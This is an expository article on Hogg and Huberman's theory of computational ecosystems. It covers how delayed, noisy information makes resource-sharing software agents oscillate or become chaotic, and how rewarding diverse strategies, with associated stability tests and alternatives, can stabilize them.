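# Hogg and Huberman on controlling chaos in distributed computational systems

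## How late information makes a population of agents unstable

A computational ecosystem is a large set of programs, called agents, that share resources such as processors, printers and databases without a central scheduler. Each agent independently chooses which resource to use, based on information that is partly wrong and somewhat out of date. In the late 1980s Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman, two physicists at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, began to work out how such a population behaves as a whole. They found that it can settle into an efficient division of the resources, but that it can also oscillate indefinitely or become chaotic, meaning that its behavior stays within bounds but never repeats, and tiny differences grow quickly. They later found a way to stabilize the population without a central controller, by rewarding agents for their performance.

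Huberman came to computing from condensed matter physics, where he had helped discover chaos in several physical systems. Hogg earned his physics degrees at Caltech and Stanford, according to the speaker notes in the Foresight Institute's *Molecular Machines*. They apply a physicist's method to computing, leaving the inner workings of each program unspecified, treating what they do not know about it as random, and studying the average behaviour of a very large number of agents. They concede that experiments must determine whether real software satisfies those assumptions.

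Hogg and Huberman had in mind the office and laboratory networks that were then spreading. In his magazine essay *The Ecology of Computation*, Huberman contrasted closed systems, where a scheduler with global knowledge controls every program, with open ones, where programs make local decisions using inconsistent and delayed information. The Xerox group built an open system called Spawn, in which tasks bid for slices of processor time on networked workstations. On a network of only nine machines, prices fluctuated but settled roughly in proportion to the machines' speeds.

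Huberman and Hogg (1988) set out the theory's basic equation in *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies*. In 1989 they and Jeffrey Kephart compared the equation with simulations in "Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems". Hogg and Huberman (1991) presented a remedy for the instability in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*. Their fullest later account is a lecture in *1992 Lectures in Complex Systems*, edited by Nadel and Stein (1993). Hogg (1998) returned to the subject alone in *Controlling chaos in distributed computational systems*.

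### The model for two resources

Suppose there are two resources, and let f be the fraction of agents using resource 1, so that 1 - f use resource 2. Each agent using resource 1 receives a payoff G1, and each agent using resource 2 receives G2. A payoff might measure how fast a task finishes or how accurate its result is. Both payoffs depend on f. If agents only compete, a resource's payoff falls as more of them use it. But agents can also help one another. In an example from the lecture in Nadel and Stein, programs leave index links in a database for later users, so the payoff rises with use until the crowding outweighs the help.

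Agents do not see these payoffs exactly. The model adds to each one a random error, normally distributed with standard deviation σ, which stands for program bugs, misreported loads, bad heuristics and whatever else corrupts an agent's judgement. The agent then picks whichever resource looks better. Since the two errors are independent, the perceived difference between the payoffs has standard deviation √2 σ, and the probability that an agent prefers resource 1 comes out as

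ρ(f) = ½ [1 + erf((G1 - G2) / 2σ)]

where erf is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from -1 to 1. If the payoffs are equal, ρ is one half. If resource 1 is better by several times σ, ρ is close to 1.

Agents reconsider at random moments, each at an average rate α. During a short time dt, then, a fraction α dt of the population chooses afresh. A share f of those agents were on resource 1 beforehand and a share ρ of them are on it afterwards, which gives the equation of motion:

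df/dt = -α (f - ρ(f))

Youssefmir and Huberman state the equation in this form in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*. They note that it leaves out random fluctuations, which shrink as the number of agents grows. The population is at rest at a fixed point, where f = ρ(f).

If information takes a time τ to reach the agents, they judge the payoffs as of time t - τ, so f(t - τ) replaces f(t) inside ρ. The f outside ρ, which counts the agents actually leaving resource 1, stays current. The delay does not move the fixed point, because f(t - τ) equals f(t) when the population is at rest.

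The group used one pair of payoffs again and again:

G1 = 4 + 7f - 5.333f²
G2 = 7 - 3(1 - f) = 4 + 3f

with α = 1 and σ = 0.25. Resource 2 is purely competitive, while resource 1 is cooperative when nearly empty and competitive when crowded. (Some of the papers write the second payoff as 7 - 3f, where f means the fraction using resource 2. Anyone who feeds the fraction on resource 1 into that formula will simulate a different system.)

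The two payoffs are equal, at 6.25, when f = 0.75. The average payoff over the whole population, fG1 + (1 - f)G2, also peaks at exactly f = 0.75. In general, agents who pursue their own payoff until no resource looks better than another need not reach the division that is best for them all. The standard case is therefore unusually favorable to decentralized choice, and its problems come only from noise and delay.

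### Why agents overshoot

Suppose the population has been evenly split for some time. At f = 0.5, resource 1 has a payoff of 6.17 and resource 2 has a payoff of 5.5, so about 97% of the agents who reconsider prefer resource 1. With fresh information, this preference would weaken as agents switched, and the flow would stop near the balance point. With information one time unit old, every agent who reconsiders during that unit still sees the even split, and by the end of it f has reached 0.80, well past the balance point. Once agents see f = 0.80, only 27% of those who reconsider prefer resource 1, and the population starts moving toward resource 2.

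The instability arises because the agents respond in the same way to the same outdated information, even though each acts sensibly and reconsiders at its own random moment. Random timing spreads their responses over a period of about 1/α, which helps only while that period is long compared with the delay.

The lecture in Nadel and Stein shows three kinds of motion as the delay grows. With short delays, f settles to a steady value close to the one an all-knowing controller would choose. With longer delays it oscillates indefinitely, and with still longer ones it becomes chaotic. In both unstable cases the population spends little time near the best division, and performance drops. Calculating an equilibrium alone will not reveal this instability. Hogg and Huberman warn people who design open systems around evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning mixes of behaviour that resist small disturbances,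 that delayed and imperfect information can rule out any such simple resting state.

Overshoot explains oscillation, but chaos needs a further ingredient, which can be found by considering a very long delay. If agents reconsider many times within one delay, f catches up completely with the old preference, and the population moves in steps where each new f is ρ evaluated at the previous f. In the standard example, if everyone starts on resource 2, both payoffs are 4, so preferences divide evenly and the next f is 0.5. When agents learn of that value, 97% choose resource 1. When they learn of the 97%, resource 1 looks overcrowded, paying 5.8 against 6.9 for resource 2, and fewer than one agent in a thousand stays on it, so f returns almost exactly to its starting value of 0.

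A cycle of three steps is possible only because ρ both rises and falls. It rises as f goes from 0 to 0.375, where resource 1's advantage is greatest, and falls beyond that, so two quite different past states can produce the same response. This folding makes chaos possible. If both payoffs were purely competitive, ρ could only fall, and the stepwise population could at worst alternate between two values. At finite delays the steps blur together, and in the published runs of the standard example, with a delay of 10, f varies chaotically.

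The 1989 simulations tested the equation with populations of individual agents. Billard (2013), in *Learning in Multi-Level Stochastic Games with Delayed Information*, credits them with showing that the equation and simulation agree, and Huberman and Hogg report that the experiments confirmed many of the theory's predictions. The experiments also showed that overly clever decision procedures could themselves induce chaos, which the theory had not predicted. Agents that try to predict the system are also part of it, and the group had a similar worry about Spawn, where programs that anticipated future loads might destabilize the market.

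Billard, drawing on the 1989 paper, notes that experimenters cannot in general average several unstable runs. Each run may oscillate with the right amplitude and frequency, but small phase shifts build up between runs until the average is flat, which can make an unstable population look stable. Experimenters therefore have to compare each run with theory first. Billard also modeled pairs of learning agents with delayed information. In his simulations, oscillations that should have died away in theory typically appeared as persistent noise, so the border between stable and unstable populations may be hard to see in raw data.

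### A stability test for one shared delay

We can calculate that border from the model. For the standard example, solving f = ρ(f) numerically gives a fixed point of f = 0.70, slightly below the 0.75 at which payoffs are equal. At the fixed point, the slope of ρ is about -3.41, the value Huberman and Hogg use in their lecture. If agents come to believe that resource 1 has one percentage point more users than before, the share of them who prefer it falls by about 3.4 points. We use k for the size of this slope.

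Now displace the population slightly from the fixed point, by an amount ε. To first order, the equation of motion becomes

dε/dt = -α [ε(t) + k ε(t - τ)]

The first term pulls the population back at once and the second pulls it back late. If ε varies as e^(λt), then λ must satisfy

λ + α + αk e^(-λτ) = 0

which is what the stability condition in Youssefmir and Huberman reduces to when all agents share one delay. The equation has infinitely many solutions for λ, most of them complex numbers. The fixed point is stable if every one has a negative real part, since each disturbance then dies out. With no delay there is a single solution, λ = -α(1 + k), and the population is stable however strongly its agents react.

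Stability ends when, with growing delay, some solution becomes purely imaginary, λ = iω, which describes a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Putting this into the equation and separating the real and imaginary parts gives two conditions:

cos(ωτ) = -1/k and ω = αk sin(ωτ)

The first has no solution if k is below 1, and in that case no delay, however long, destabilizes the fixed point. If k is above 1, the two together give ω = α√(k² - 1) and the critical delay

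τc = arccos(-1/k) / (α√(k² - 1))

For k = 3.41 and α = 1, the population becomes unstable when the delay exceeds 0.57. The unit of time is the average interval between one agent's decisions, so a population whose agents reconsider every ten seconds on average becomes unstable once its information is more than about six seconds old. The first lasting swings have a period of 1.9 units, a little over three times the delay. By the same equation, the population returns to rest without overshooting only if the delay is below about 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.57, it overshoots and the swings die away.

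These delays are short. The published demonstrations with these payoffs start from delays of 5 or 10, about nine and seventeen times the critical value, so they show a population far into the unstable range.

Stability depends on α and τ only through their product, so agents that reconsider twice as often need information twice as fresh. A designer with only a rough estimate of k can use π/(2αk) as a safe rule of thumb, because it is always smaller than the critical delay. In the standard example it gives 0.46. The test assumes that ρ slopes downwards at the fixed point. An upward slope steeper than 1, which strongly cooperative payoffs can produce, makes a fixed point unstable even without delay. The test also covers only small disturbances, so it does not rule out that a large shock could start a lasting swing at a delay somewhat below the critical one.

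### What uncertainty does to the balance

The slope k depends on σ. If agents perceive payoffs precisely, a small change in f flips nearly all of their preferences together, so k is large. Noise in their perception makes the response more gradual and k smaller. The following results come from repeating the calculation for other values of σ, with everything else in the standard example unchanged.

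| Uncertainty σ | Fixed point f | Slope size k | Critical delay | Average payoff at the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.72 | 7.0 | 0.25 | 6.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 3.4 | 0.57 | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 6.20 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.70 | none | 6.13 |

More uncertainty makes the population more stable. Once σ exceeds roughly 0.75, k drops below 1 and no delay can destabilize the fixed point. As σ approaches zero, k grows without limit and the critical delay shrinks to zero. Agents with perfect judgement and slightly old information therefore form the least stable population, so giving agents better estimates of the payoffs without reducing the delay won't cure instability.

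As the noise σ grows, the fixed point moves away from 0.75 towards an even split, because agents who can barely tell the resources apart choose almost at random. This lowers the average payoff. The loss is small in this example, only 2% of the maximum of 6.25 at σ = 1, because the average payoff is nearly flat around its peak. At a completely even split the loss would be 7%, and near-random choice would lose considerably more where one resource is far better than the other. Hogg and Huberman's remedy leaves the noise unchanged and addresses the other half of the problem, which is that all the agents react to information of the same age.

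## The reward mechanism and how to check that it will work

Hogg and Huberman's remedy gives each agent a second decision. Besides choosing a resource, an agent now and then chooses a strategy, meaning a rule for turning information into a choice of resource. In the simplest version, strategies differ only in their delay, so an agent using strategy s judges the payoffs as they stood a time τ_s ago. Nobody needs to know in advance which strategies are good. The procedure has four steps:

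1. Supply several strategies and start at least a few agents on each.
2. Let every agent reconsider its resource at rate α, as before, using its current strategy.
3. Credit each strategy with the payoff that its users actually earn.
4. Let every agent reconsider its strategy at rate γ, and choose each strategy with a probability equal to that strategy's share of the total payoff.

Let f_s be the fraction of agents using strategy s, and let f_1s and f_2s be the fractions that use strategy s and are on resource 1 or resource 2. The probability in step 4 is then

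η_s = (f_1s G1 + f_2s G2) / (f G1 + (1 - f) G2)

The numerator is what the users of s earn together, and the denominator is what the whole population earns. Youssefmir and Huberman, who credit the mechanism to the 1991 paper, describe the resulting motion with one equation for the use of resources and one for the strategy mix:

df/dt = -α (f - Σ f_s ρ_s)

df_s/dt = -γ (f_s - η_s)

Here ρ_s is the probability that a user of strategy s prefers resource 1, which is ρ evaluated at f(t - τ_s). Anyone simulating the system also needs to track f_1s, because η_s depends on it:

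df_1s/dt = α (f_s ρ_s - f_1s) + γ (f η_s - f_1s)

The first term covers agents using s who reconsider their resource. The second covers agents who change strategy but keep their resource, and it assumes that their choice of strategy does not depend on which resource they use. Youssefmir and Huberman consider this assumption natural as long as agents change resources regularly.

The equation for the strategy mix is easier to read in another form. If the users of s earn Ḡ_s on average and the whole population earns Ḡ, it becomes

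df_s/dt = γ f_s (Ḡ_s / Ḡ - 1)

which is a form of the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. A strategy gains users at a rate set by how far, in percentage terms, its users beat the average. A designer should therefore take care over the zero point of the payoffs. Adding 100 to both payoffs would leave every choice of resource unchanged, but it would slow selection to a crawl, because the same differences would then be tiny percentages. Negative payoffs would make the formula meaningless.

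### Carrying it out without a controller

An agent can follow this rule without knowing the population's total payoff. It can look at some other agents, pick one with probability proportional to that agent's payoff, and copy its strategy. If it sampled the whole population, it would choose strategy s with probability exactly η_s, and a small sample approximates this.

Youssefmir and Huberman suggest this kind of copying and a second method, in which agents keep records of how well strategies have performed. These records give the average payoff per user, but η_s also depends on how many users a strategy has, so a population of record keepers would follow the equations only loosely. Youssefmir and Huberman expect both methods to have the same net effect, since both move agents towards strategies that perform well.

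The group's computing market, Spawn, also worked without a controller, and a task's funds served as its priority. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) remarked in *Spawn* that human economies may be more stable than computer networks because people's opinions and ways of deciding are very diverse, while the programs in a network are potentially less so.

### Why rewarding success produces diversity

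One might expect selection to make a population more uniform, as the best strategy displaces the others. In this system it does the opposite, because how well a strategy does depends on what everyone else is doing. Let x_s be the fraction of a strategy's users who are on resource 1. Their average payoff exceeds the population's average by

(x_s - f)(G1 - G2)

So a strategy's share of the population grows when its users favor the better resource more than the population as a whole does. At the moment when 97% of the agents are on resource 1, it yields 5.8 and resource 2 yields 6.9. If the users of some minority strategy divide evenly between the resources, they average 6.3, while the population averages 5.8. With γ = 1, the strategy's share is then growing at about 9% per time unit. When too many agents later switch to resource 2, G1 - G2 changes sign, and strategies whose users are still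 on resource 1 gain share. Throughout the swings, the rewards favor strategies whose users are out of step with the majority. As more agents get out of step, fewer of them move together, and the swings shrink.

If the population swings with a regular period, information exactly one period old is as good as fresh information, so agents with longer delays can do better than agents with shorter ones. Youssefmir and Huberman mention that strategies based on past behavior may exploit such periodicity. But a long-delay strategy cannot profitably take over the whole population, because once most agents used it, other strategies would gain by moving out of phase with them.

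Selection stops once f stops fluctuating. When f is constant, old and new information are identical, so the users of every strategy divide between the resources in the same proportion (x_s = f), and every strategy has the same average payoff. This is true even though the resources still give slightly different payoffs at the fixed point, 6.29 for resource 1 and 6.10 for resource 2 in the standard example. Selection therefore does not continue until all users have the same delay, which would bring the instability back.

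### The demonstration

Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate the mechanism with the standard example and γ = 1. They supply 100 strategies with evenly spaced delays from 5 to 45, start 99% of the agents on a delay of 5, and solve the equations numerically. At first f varies chaotically. As agents change strategies, the chaos gives way to oscillations that die away, leaving f constant. The strategy mix also settles, but its final state is not unique because selection does not favor one mix over another once f is steady. They add that the population settles again after sudden disturbances.

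If all the agents used the same one of the 100 strategies, the population would be unstable, because even the shortest delay, 5, is far above the critical delay of 0.57. The population became stable because the agents used information of many different ages, none of it fresher and most of it older than what they had started with.

The other 1% of the agents were essential, because a strategy with no users earns nothing, so its η_s is zero and no agent ever adopts it. In the demonstration, each of the 99 minority strategies started with about one agent in ten thousand. That is enough in equations that treat the population as continuous, but in a real population of a few thousand agents, many of those strategies would have no users. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents, they started only 80% on a delay of 5, which left about ten agents for each of the other strategies.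 They also barred agents from leaving any strategy with fewer than five users. A designer needs some safeguard of this kind, because the reward mechanism cannot bring back a strategy that dies out by chance.

### Testing a strategy mix

We can check in advance whether a given mix is stable, much as we did for one shared delay. Youssefmir and Huberman, again drawing on the 1991 paper, give the condition

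λ + α - α Σ f_s ρ'_s e^(-λτ_s) = 0

where ρ'_s is the slope of ρ_s at the fixed point, and the fixed point satisfies f = Σ f_s ρ_s(f). The mix is stable if every solution λ has a negative real part. If the strategies differ only in delay, every slope equals -k, with k = 3.41 in the standard example, and the fixed point stays at f = 0.70 whatever the mix.

The switching rate γ does not appear in the condition. Exchanging one delay for another at the fixed point does not change an agent's preference between the resources, so γ does not affect whether a mix is stable. It does affect how quickly the population moves from one mix to another.

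**Some agents with fresh information.** Suppose a fraction p of the agents have no delay and the others have delays of any length. The condition becomes

λ + α(1 + kp) + αk Σ f_s e^(-λτ_s) = 0

where the sum now covers only the delayed agents. If λ had a zero or positive real part, the first two terms together would have a size of at least α(1 + kp), while the delayed term could not be larger than αk(1 - p). The terms cannot cancel if the first of these sizes is greater than the second, which requires

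p > (k - 1) / 2k

For k = 3.41 this gives a threshold of 35%, so if slightly more than a third of the agents have fresh information, the rest can have arbitrarily old information. The threshold rises as agents react more sharply, to 43% when σ is 0.125, but it never exceeds one half. A designer who can supply fresh information to half the agents therefore doesn't need to estimate k, provided ρ slopes downwards at the fixed point. In the standard example, the calculated threshold is still 35% if the "fresh" information is up to about 0.3 time units old.

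This kind of mix also helps explain a claim in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, that the reward mechanism takes the population from chaos to a stable fixed point through a series of bifurcations. A bifurcation is a change in the type of motion that occurs when some quantity passes a threshold. Here that quantity is the strategy mix, which the agents change themselves, whereas in most studies of chaos an experimenter adjusts it.

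Suppose all the agents start with a delay of 5. Calculation shows that the fixed point is then unstable, and small disturbances can grow into swings at three different frequencies. If agents gradually move to a strategy with no delay, one of these swings stops growing when about 7% of the agents have moved, another at 25%, and the last at 34%, after which the fixed point is stable. These thresholds apply only to small disturbances. Large, chaotic motion may change from one type to another at different percentages, which have to be found by simulation.

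**A spread of old information.** If no strategy has a short delay, the agents have to cancel one another's reactions. To test such a mix, imagine a steady swing with frequency ω passing through the population. The agents' delayed reactions return it with a changed size and timing, given by

L(ω) = k Σ f_s e^(-iωτ_s) / (1 + iω/α)

The swing reinforces itself at frequencies where L is a negative real number, meaning its phase reaches -π. If the size of L at every such frequency, called the loop gain, is below 1, the swing shrinks on each pass and the mix is stable.

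For delays spread evenly within h of their mean m, the sum equals e^(-iωm) sin(ωh)/(ωh). The values below, calculated for the standard example, compare four mixes whose shortest delay is 5. Each gain listed is the largest at which a swing reinforces itself.

| Strategy mix | Loop gain | Period of that swing | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents at delay 5 | 3.0 | 12 | no |
| Half at delay 5, half at delay 15 | 2.9 | 11 | no |
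| Even spread from 5 to 25 | 1.6 | 32 | no |
| Even spread from 5 to 45 | 0.93 | 52 | yes |

The second mix shows why two strategies may not be enough. Delays of 5 and 15 nearly cancel each other for slow swings with a period of about 22. But for swings with a period of about 11, the delays are about one full period apart, so both groups react at almost the same point in the cycle and the population is hardly better off than with one delay. A broad spread of delays avoids this problem because no single period can make all the groups react together.

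A continuous, even spread of delays from 5 to 45 is only just stable. A fall in the uncertainty σ from 0.25 to about 0.23 would make it unstable. With exactly 100 separate delays, as in the demonstration, the gain is 0.89, because they cover the range slightly differently from a continuous spread.

The 1991 paper also established a "minimal amount of diversity" needed for stability. In the standard example, an even spread of delays that starts at 5 must extend to about 42, so the range used in the demonstration is only slightly wider than necessary. When all the delays are much longer than 1/α, the longest must be about seven times the shortest. These minimums apply to even spreads with k = 3.41. The diversity needed depends heavily on which strategies are available, as the case of fresh information shows.

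*Beliefs and Cooperation* reports a similar effect in a related model, where a group of agents choose to cooperate or defect. Its opportunistic agents oscillate when delays are long and uncertainty is low, but either more uncertainty or more diversity can stabilize them, however long the delay.

A designer can use the test to find out whether any mix of the available strategies is stable. If none is, the reward mechanism cannot stabilize the system. If one is, selection may still not reach it, and Youssefmir and Huberman rely on numerical solutions and simulations to check whether it does. Offering more diversity than the minimum is sensible, because selection stops as soon as the population comes to rest. The mix at that point may be close to the border of stability, and random changes can later push it across, causing a burst of instability.

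### Strategies that favor one resource

Agents can also become diverse while sharing a single delay, if their strategies have different biases. Youssefmir and Huberman add a bias b_s to the perceived advantage of resource 1:

ρ_s = ½ [1 + erf((G1 - G2 + b_s) / 2σ)]

Hogg and Huberman gave all the agents a delay of 10 and supplied 20 strategies with biases between -1 and 1. When they solved the equations, the population settled where the two payoffs were equal. In the standard example, this is f = 0.75, the best possible division, whereas strategies that differ only in delay leave the population at 0.70.

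The difference follows from the earlier formula for a strategy's advantage, (x_s - f)(G1 - G2). Agents with different biases divide differently between the resources even when f is constant, so x_s - f is not zero for all of them. Selection therefore continues until G1 - G2 is zero, which corrects the shift that uncertainty had caused.

Biases stabilize the population because a strongly biased agent hardly reacts to new information. At f = 0.75, an unbiased agent's preference has a slope of -4.5. With a bias of 1 or -1, the slope is -0.08, since the agent almost always chooses its favorite. For a shared delay of 10, stability requires the average slope to be smaller than about 1.04 in magnitude. A population with three quarters of its agents at a bias of 1 and one quarter at -1 easily meets this condition and puts very nearly 75% of the agents on resource 1. An equal number of agents at every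 bias from -1 to 1 would not work, because the payoffs would not balance and selection would change the mix. With biases, the stability test assumes a fixed mix, so it does not cover the effects of agents switching between biases.

Kurihara and Tanaka (2004), in *Effects of time dependence of reevaluation rate on Hogg-Huberman model*, tested biases in a discrete-time version of the model with three resources. Biases again suppressed the oscillations, and the agents' total payoff was higher than under chaos. When the re-evaluation rate depended on payoffs, biases still damped the motion but sometimes lowered the total payoff.

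Strong biases are also a disadvantage in a changing environment. If one resource suddenly becomes much slower, agents with different delays will move away from it as soon as they receive that information. Agents strongly biased toward it will mostly stay until they change strategy, so a population that relies on strong biases can adapt only about as fast as the reward mechanism changes its mix of strategies.

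## Where the mechanism falls short, and the alternatives

In the equations, a population that settles stays settled, but a population of individual agents may not. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 agents with the 100 delays from 5 to 45, f settled close to its predicted value but occasionally went through bursts of large oscillations that then died away. Bursts also occurred in a simulation with 20 biases in place of the delays.

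### Why the bursts occur

Small fluctuations around the fixed point are unavoidable because agents choose partly at random. The bursts have a different cause. While f is constant, strategies with different delays bring the same reward, so an agent that reconsiders picks each strategy with a probability equal to that strategy's current share of the population. On average, the mix of strategies does not change. But in a finite population, by chance, slightly more agents will join a strategy than leave it. Nothing reverses this, because the new mix brings the same reward as the old one, so the mix drifts at random.

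The mix of strategies may eventually drift until it fails the stability test. Then f begins to fluctuate, some strategies again earn more than others, and the rewards push the mix back into the stable region, usually to a different point.

Youssefmir and Huberman followed this process in a smaller case, with 2,000 agents and delays of 0, 3 and 5. With the standard payoffs, the share of agents who need fresh information falls from 34% if all the others have a delay of 5 to about 25% if the others are split evenly between delays of 3 and 5. They plotted the simulated mix from time 4,800 to 6,600. It moved around the stable region in no particular direction, crossed the border, and returned after a burst began.

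The speed of the drift is easy to estimate. If a strategy has a share p of a population of N agents at rest, the variance of that share grows by 2γp(1 - p)/N per time unit. The time it typically takes to drift a distance d is therefore about

t ≈ d²N / (2γp(1 - p))

With 2,000 agents and γ = 0.2, a strategy used by half the population drifts ten percentage points in about 200 time units.

The formula also shows why a large population gives little protection. The waiting time for a large excursion grows only in proportion to N, because no force pulls the mix back towards a safe value. With such a force, large excursions would become exponentially rarer as N grew. Youssefmir and Huberman likewise conclude that stability improves with population size more slowly than the usual corrections for random fluctuations suggest.

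The mix of strategies is slightly less free to drift when the strategies differ in bias than when they differ in delay. If a change in the mix moves f away from the point of equal payoffs, some strategies earn more than others and the rewards correct the change. But many mixes of biases produce the same f, so with 20 biases the mix can still drift in 18 independent directions, compared with 99 for 100 delays.

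Youssefmir and Huberman suggest that the same process may explain why volatile periods cluster in stock returns and exchange rates. They concede that in times of high inflation, these bursts of volatility may instead be amplified responses to outside shocks. Bursts in a computational ecosystem could also have either cause, so the strategy mix is worth recording along with resource use. If the mix recorded just before a burst fails the stability test, drift probably caused the burst.

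### Choosing the switching rate

In the simulations with three delays, bursts were rarer at γ = 0.01 than at γ = 0.2, but they lasted longer. A low switching rate slows the drift, but it equally slows the recovery, because agents can abandon a bad mix only when they reconsider their strategies. By the formula above, the ten-point drift that takes 200 time units at γ = 0.2 takes 4,000 at γ = 0.01.

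Since drift and recovery are both proportional to γ, changing γ should have little effect on the share of time that the population spends in bursts. This is a rough rule, and it assumes that swings grow and fade faster than the mix changes. Where it holds, the choice of γ depends on whether a few long disruptions or many short ones would do more harm. A high γ suits a system whose users can wait out a brief slowdown.

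Freezing the mix as soon as the population settles would stop the drift. Youssefmir and Huberman warn against this, because the payoffs may later change and make the frozen mix unstable. They do not examine a compromise in which agents reconsider their strategies often while f is swinging and rarely while it is steady. By the estimate above, this would slow the drift without slowing the recovery. If the strategies include biases, it would also slow the correction of f after a small change in the payoffs.

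### Minimum numbers and random exploration

The floor of five users per strategy matters more over time than at the start, because random copying gradually destroys diversity. Without the floor, in a population of 5,000 at rest with γ = 1, the probability that two randomly chosen agents use different strategies would halve about every 1,700 time units. When a burst came, the strategies needed to end it might no longer exist.

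However, the floor does not prevent bursts. With 100 strategies, it fixes the choices of at most 500 of the 5,000 agents, and the mix of strategies among the rest can still drift. In a population of 2,000, it would guarantee fresh information to only 0.25% of the agents, but stability requires at least 25%. A designer who can supply fresh information could set a much higher floor for that one strategy. A floor of 36% would keep the standard example stable whatever the other agents did. Because all delays have the same payoff at equilibrium, this floor would not reduce payoffs there unless fresh information itself was expensive.

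Another possible safeguard is random exploration, where an agent reconsidering its strategy ignores the rewards with probability β and picks any of the S strategies with equal probability. At the fixed point, Youssefmir and Huberman show, the mix then obeys

df_s/dt = -γβ (f_s - 1/S)

so it moves steadily towards an even mix. If the even mix is itself unstable, exploration carries the population out of the stable region and adds to the bursts.

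The same equation implies that exploration should help if the even mix is safely stable. With delays of 0, 3 and 5, an even mix gives a third of the agents fresh information, which is more than enough for stability. In a population of 2,000 with β = 0.1, each strategy's share would typically stay within three or four percentage points of a third. With the 100 delays from 5 to 45, the even mix is only just stable, so exploration offers less protection. A designer can avoid this problem by having explorers choose strategies from any mix, even or uneven, that comfortably passes the stability test.

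### A stable population can still waste its resources

Even a population that stays at its fixed point might use its resources badly. The problem doesn't appear in the standard example, because f = 0.75 both equalizes the payoffs and maximizes the population's total payoff, but this is only because two effects cancel exactly. When a few more agents move to resource 1 at that point, its payoff falls at a rate of 1 per unit of f for three quarters of the population, while the payoff of resource 2 rises at a rate of 3 for the remaining quarter. With most other payoffs, these effects would not cancel, so the fixed point would not maximize the total.

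If instead G1 = 1 - f and G2 = 0, resource 1 is useful until it is full and resource 2 is worthless. The average payoff is f(1 - f), which peaks at 1/4 when half the agents use resource 1. But an agent on resource 2 can gain by moving as long as resource 1's payoff is positive. The payoffs are equal only at f = 1, where every agent gets 0.

Uncertainty helps here. With σ = 0.25, agents who differ only in their delays rest at f = 0.76 and earn 0.18 on average, because many of them stay on the worthless resource by mistake. Biases between -1 and 1 correct for the uncertainty. That correction took the standard example to its best division, but here it removes the accidental benefit. Only users of resource 1 earn anything, so the rewards always favor the strategy most biased towards it. When nearly everyone has adopted that strategy, the population is stable at any delay, but f is 0.998, almost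 the worst division, and the average payoff is about 0.002, less than 1% of what is possible.

Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, argues that public-goods problems can arise even when designers build the whole system for a single goal, such as solving a problem jointly, and not only among selfish programs with different owners. In a public-goods problem, all agents benefit from a contribution whether or not they helped to make it. Conflicting incentives are the familiar cause, but Hogg shows that limited information can be enough. For instance, an agent that sees only the payoffs of the two resources cannot tell how much its own move lowers the other agents' payoffs.

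A designer can include that loss in the payoffs. In the example, each additional user of resource 1 reduces the existing users' combined payoff by f, so the agents should treat resource 1's payoff as 1 - 2f. Adding a constant to both payoffs keeps them positive for the reward formula. The equilibrium is then f = 0.5, and the average payoff before subtracting the loss is the full 1/4.

But the charge also makes agents react more sharply to crowding. It raises the slope k from about 0.89, at which no delay can destabilize the population, to 2.26, at which a shared delay above 1.0 does. The reward mechanism is now useful because its fixed point is the efficient one. Giving fresh information to 28% of the agents would also be enough to stabilize the population.

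Shibata (柴田), Sakawa (坂和) and colleagues (2005) found the same conflict in simulations of an extended Hogg-Huberman model, reported in *拡張Hogg-Hubermanモデルの情報の不確かさがエージェントに及ぼす影響の分析*. They chose payoffs that are equal at f = 0.667, where the average payoff is 5.67, but have their highest total at f = 0.925, where the average is 6.04. Considerate agents, who took their effect on everyone else into account, had the better equilibrium, but their decisions were about six times as sensitive to small changes in f near equilibrium. With information one step old, they oscillated so widely that they earned less in total over 500 steps than selfish agents did.

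A population split equally between considerate and selfish agents did better than either type alone. The considerate agents all soon moved to resource 1 and stayed there, while the selfish agents swung only slightly. The 1991 reward mechanism would not preserve this mix. When f is above 0.667, resource 1 pays less than resource 2, so the considerate agents earn less than average and their strategy would lose agents to the selfish one. To keep them, a designer would have to reward agents for their effect on total earnings rather than for what they earn themselves.

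### Rival remedies

The alternatives also try to stop agents from reacting together or too strongly, but most use a remedy chosen in advance instead of letting the agents find one. The alternative closest to Hogg and Huberman's mechanism is to keep a permanent variety of agents. *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* (Thomas and Sycara, 1998) compares two ways of creating that variety. Agents can have different preferences between the resources, or they can have different transaction costs, so that each needs a different expected gain before it will switch.

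Thomas and Sycara proved that, in an idealized population of infinitely many agents, varied preferences move the fixed point away from that of the unbiased system, which guarantees a suboptimal result. Hogg and Huberman's biased strategies avoid this in the standard example only because the rewards keep adjusting the mix of strategies.

Transaction costs that vary among agents don't change the fixed point. When the payoffs are equal, no agent has a reason to pay any cost to move, and when they differ slightly, only the agents with the lowest costs move. Thomas and Sycara proved that the idealized system is then a contraction mapping, meaning that each step brings any two possible states closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so the system converges to the same point from any start. This guarantee is stronger than that of the stability test, which covers only small disturbances. In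 their simulations of finite populations, transaction costs gave stability and nearly optimal payoffs only under certain conditions.

They describe such a population as a decentralized root-finding method, because it searches for the f at which the difference between the payoffs is zero. In a companion paper, *Heterogeneity, Root-finding, and Decentralization* (1998), Thomas and Sycara used varied responses to payoff signals to imitate two centralized algorithms, Newton's method and Gallager's algorithm for routing flows through a network. The simulated results were comparable to those of the originals, and the agents did not have to communicate or negotiate. Newton's method sets the size of each step from the slope of the function, which suggests that a designer has to set transaction costs high enough for the population's slope to keep it from overstepping.

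An even simpler alternative is to smooth the information. In *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments* (2004), Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues extended the Hogg-Huberman model to any number of agents and resources and added a first-order exponential filter, which replaces each new reading with a weighted average of that reading and the previous filtered value, so the influence of old readings fades gradually. They also proposed a method based on averaging the payoff functions for each shared resource, and they report that it gave a stable response and converged reasonably quickly.

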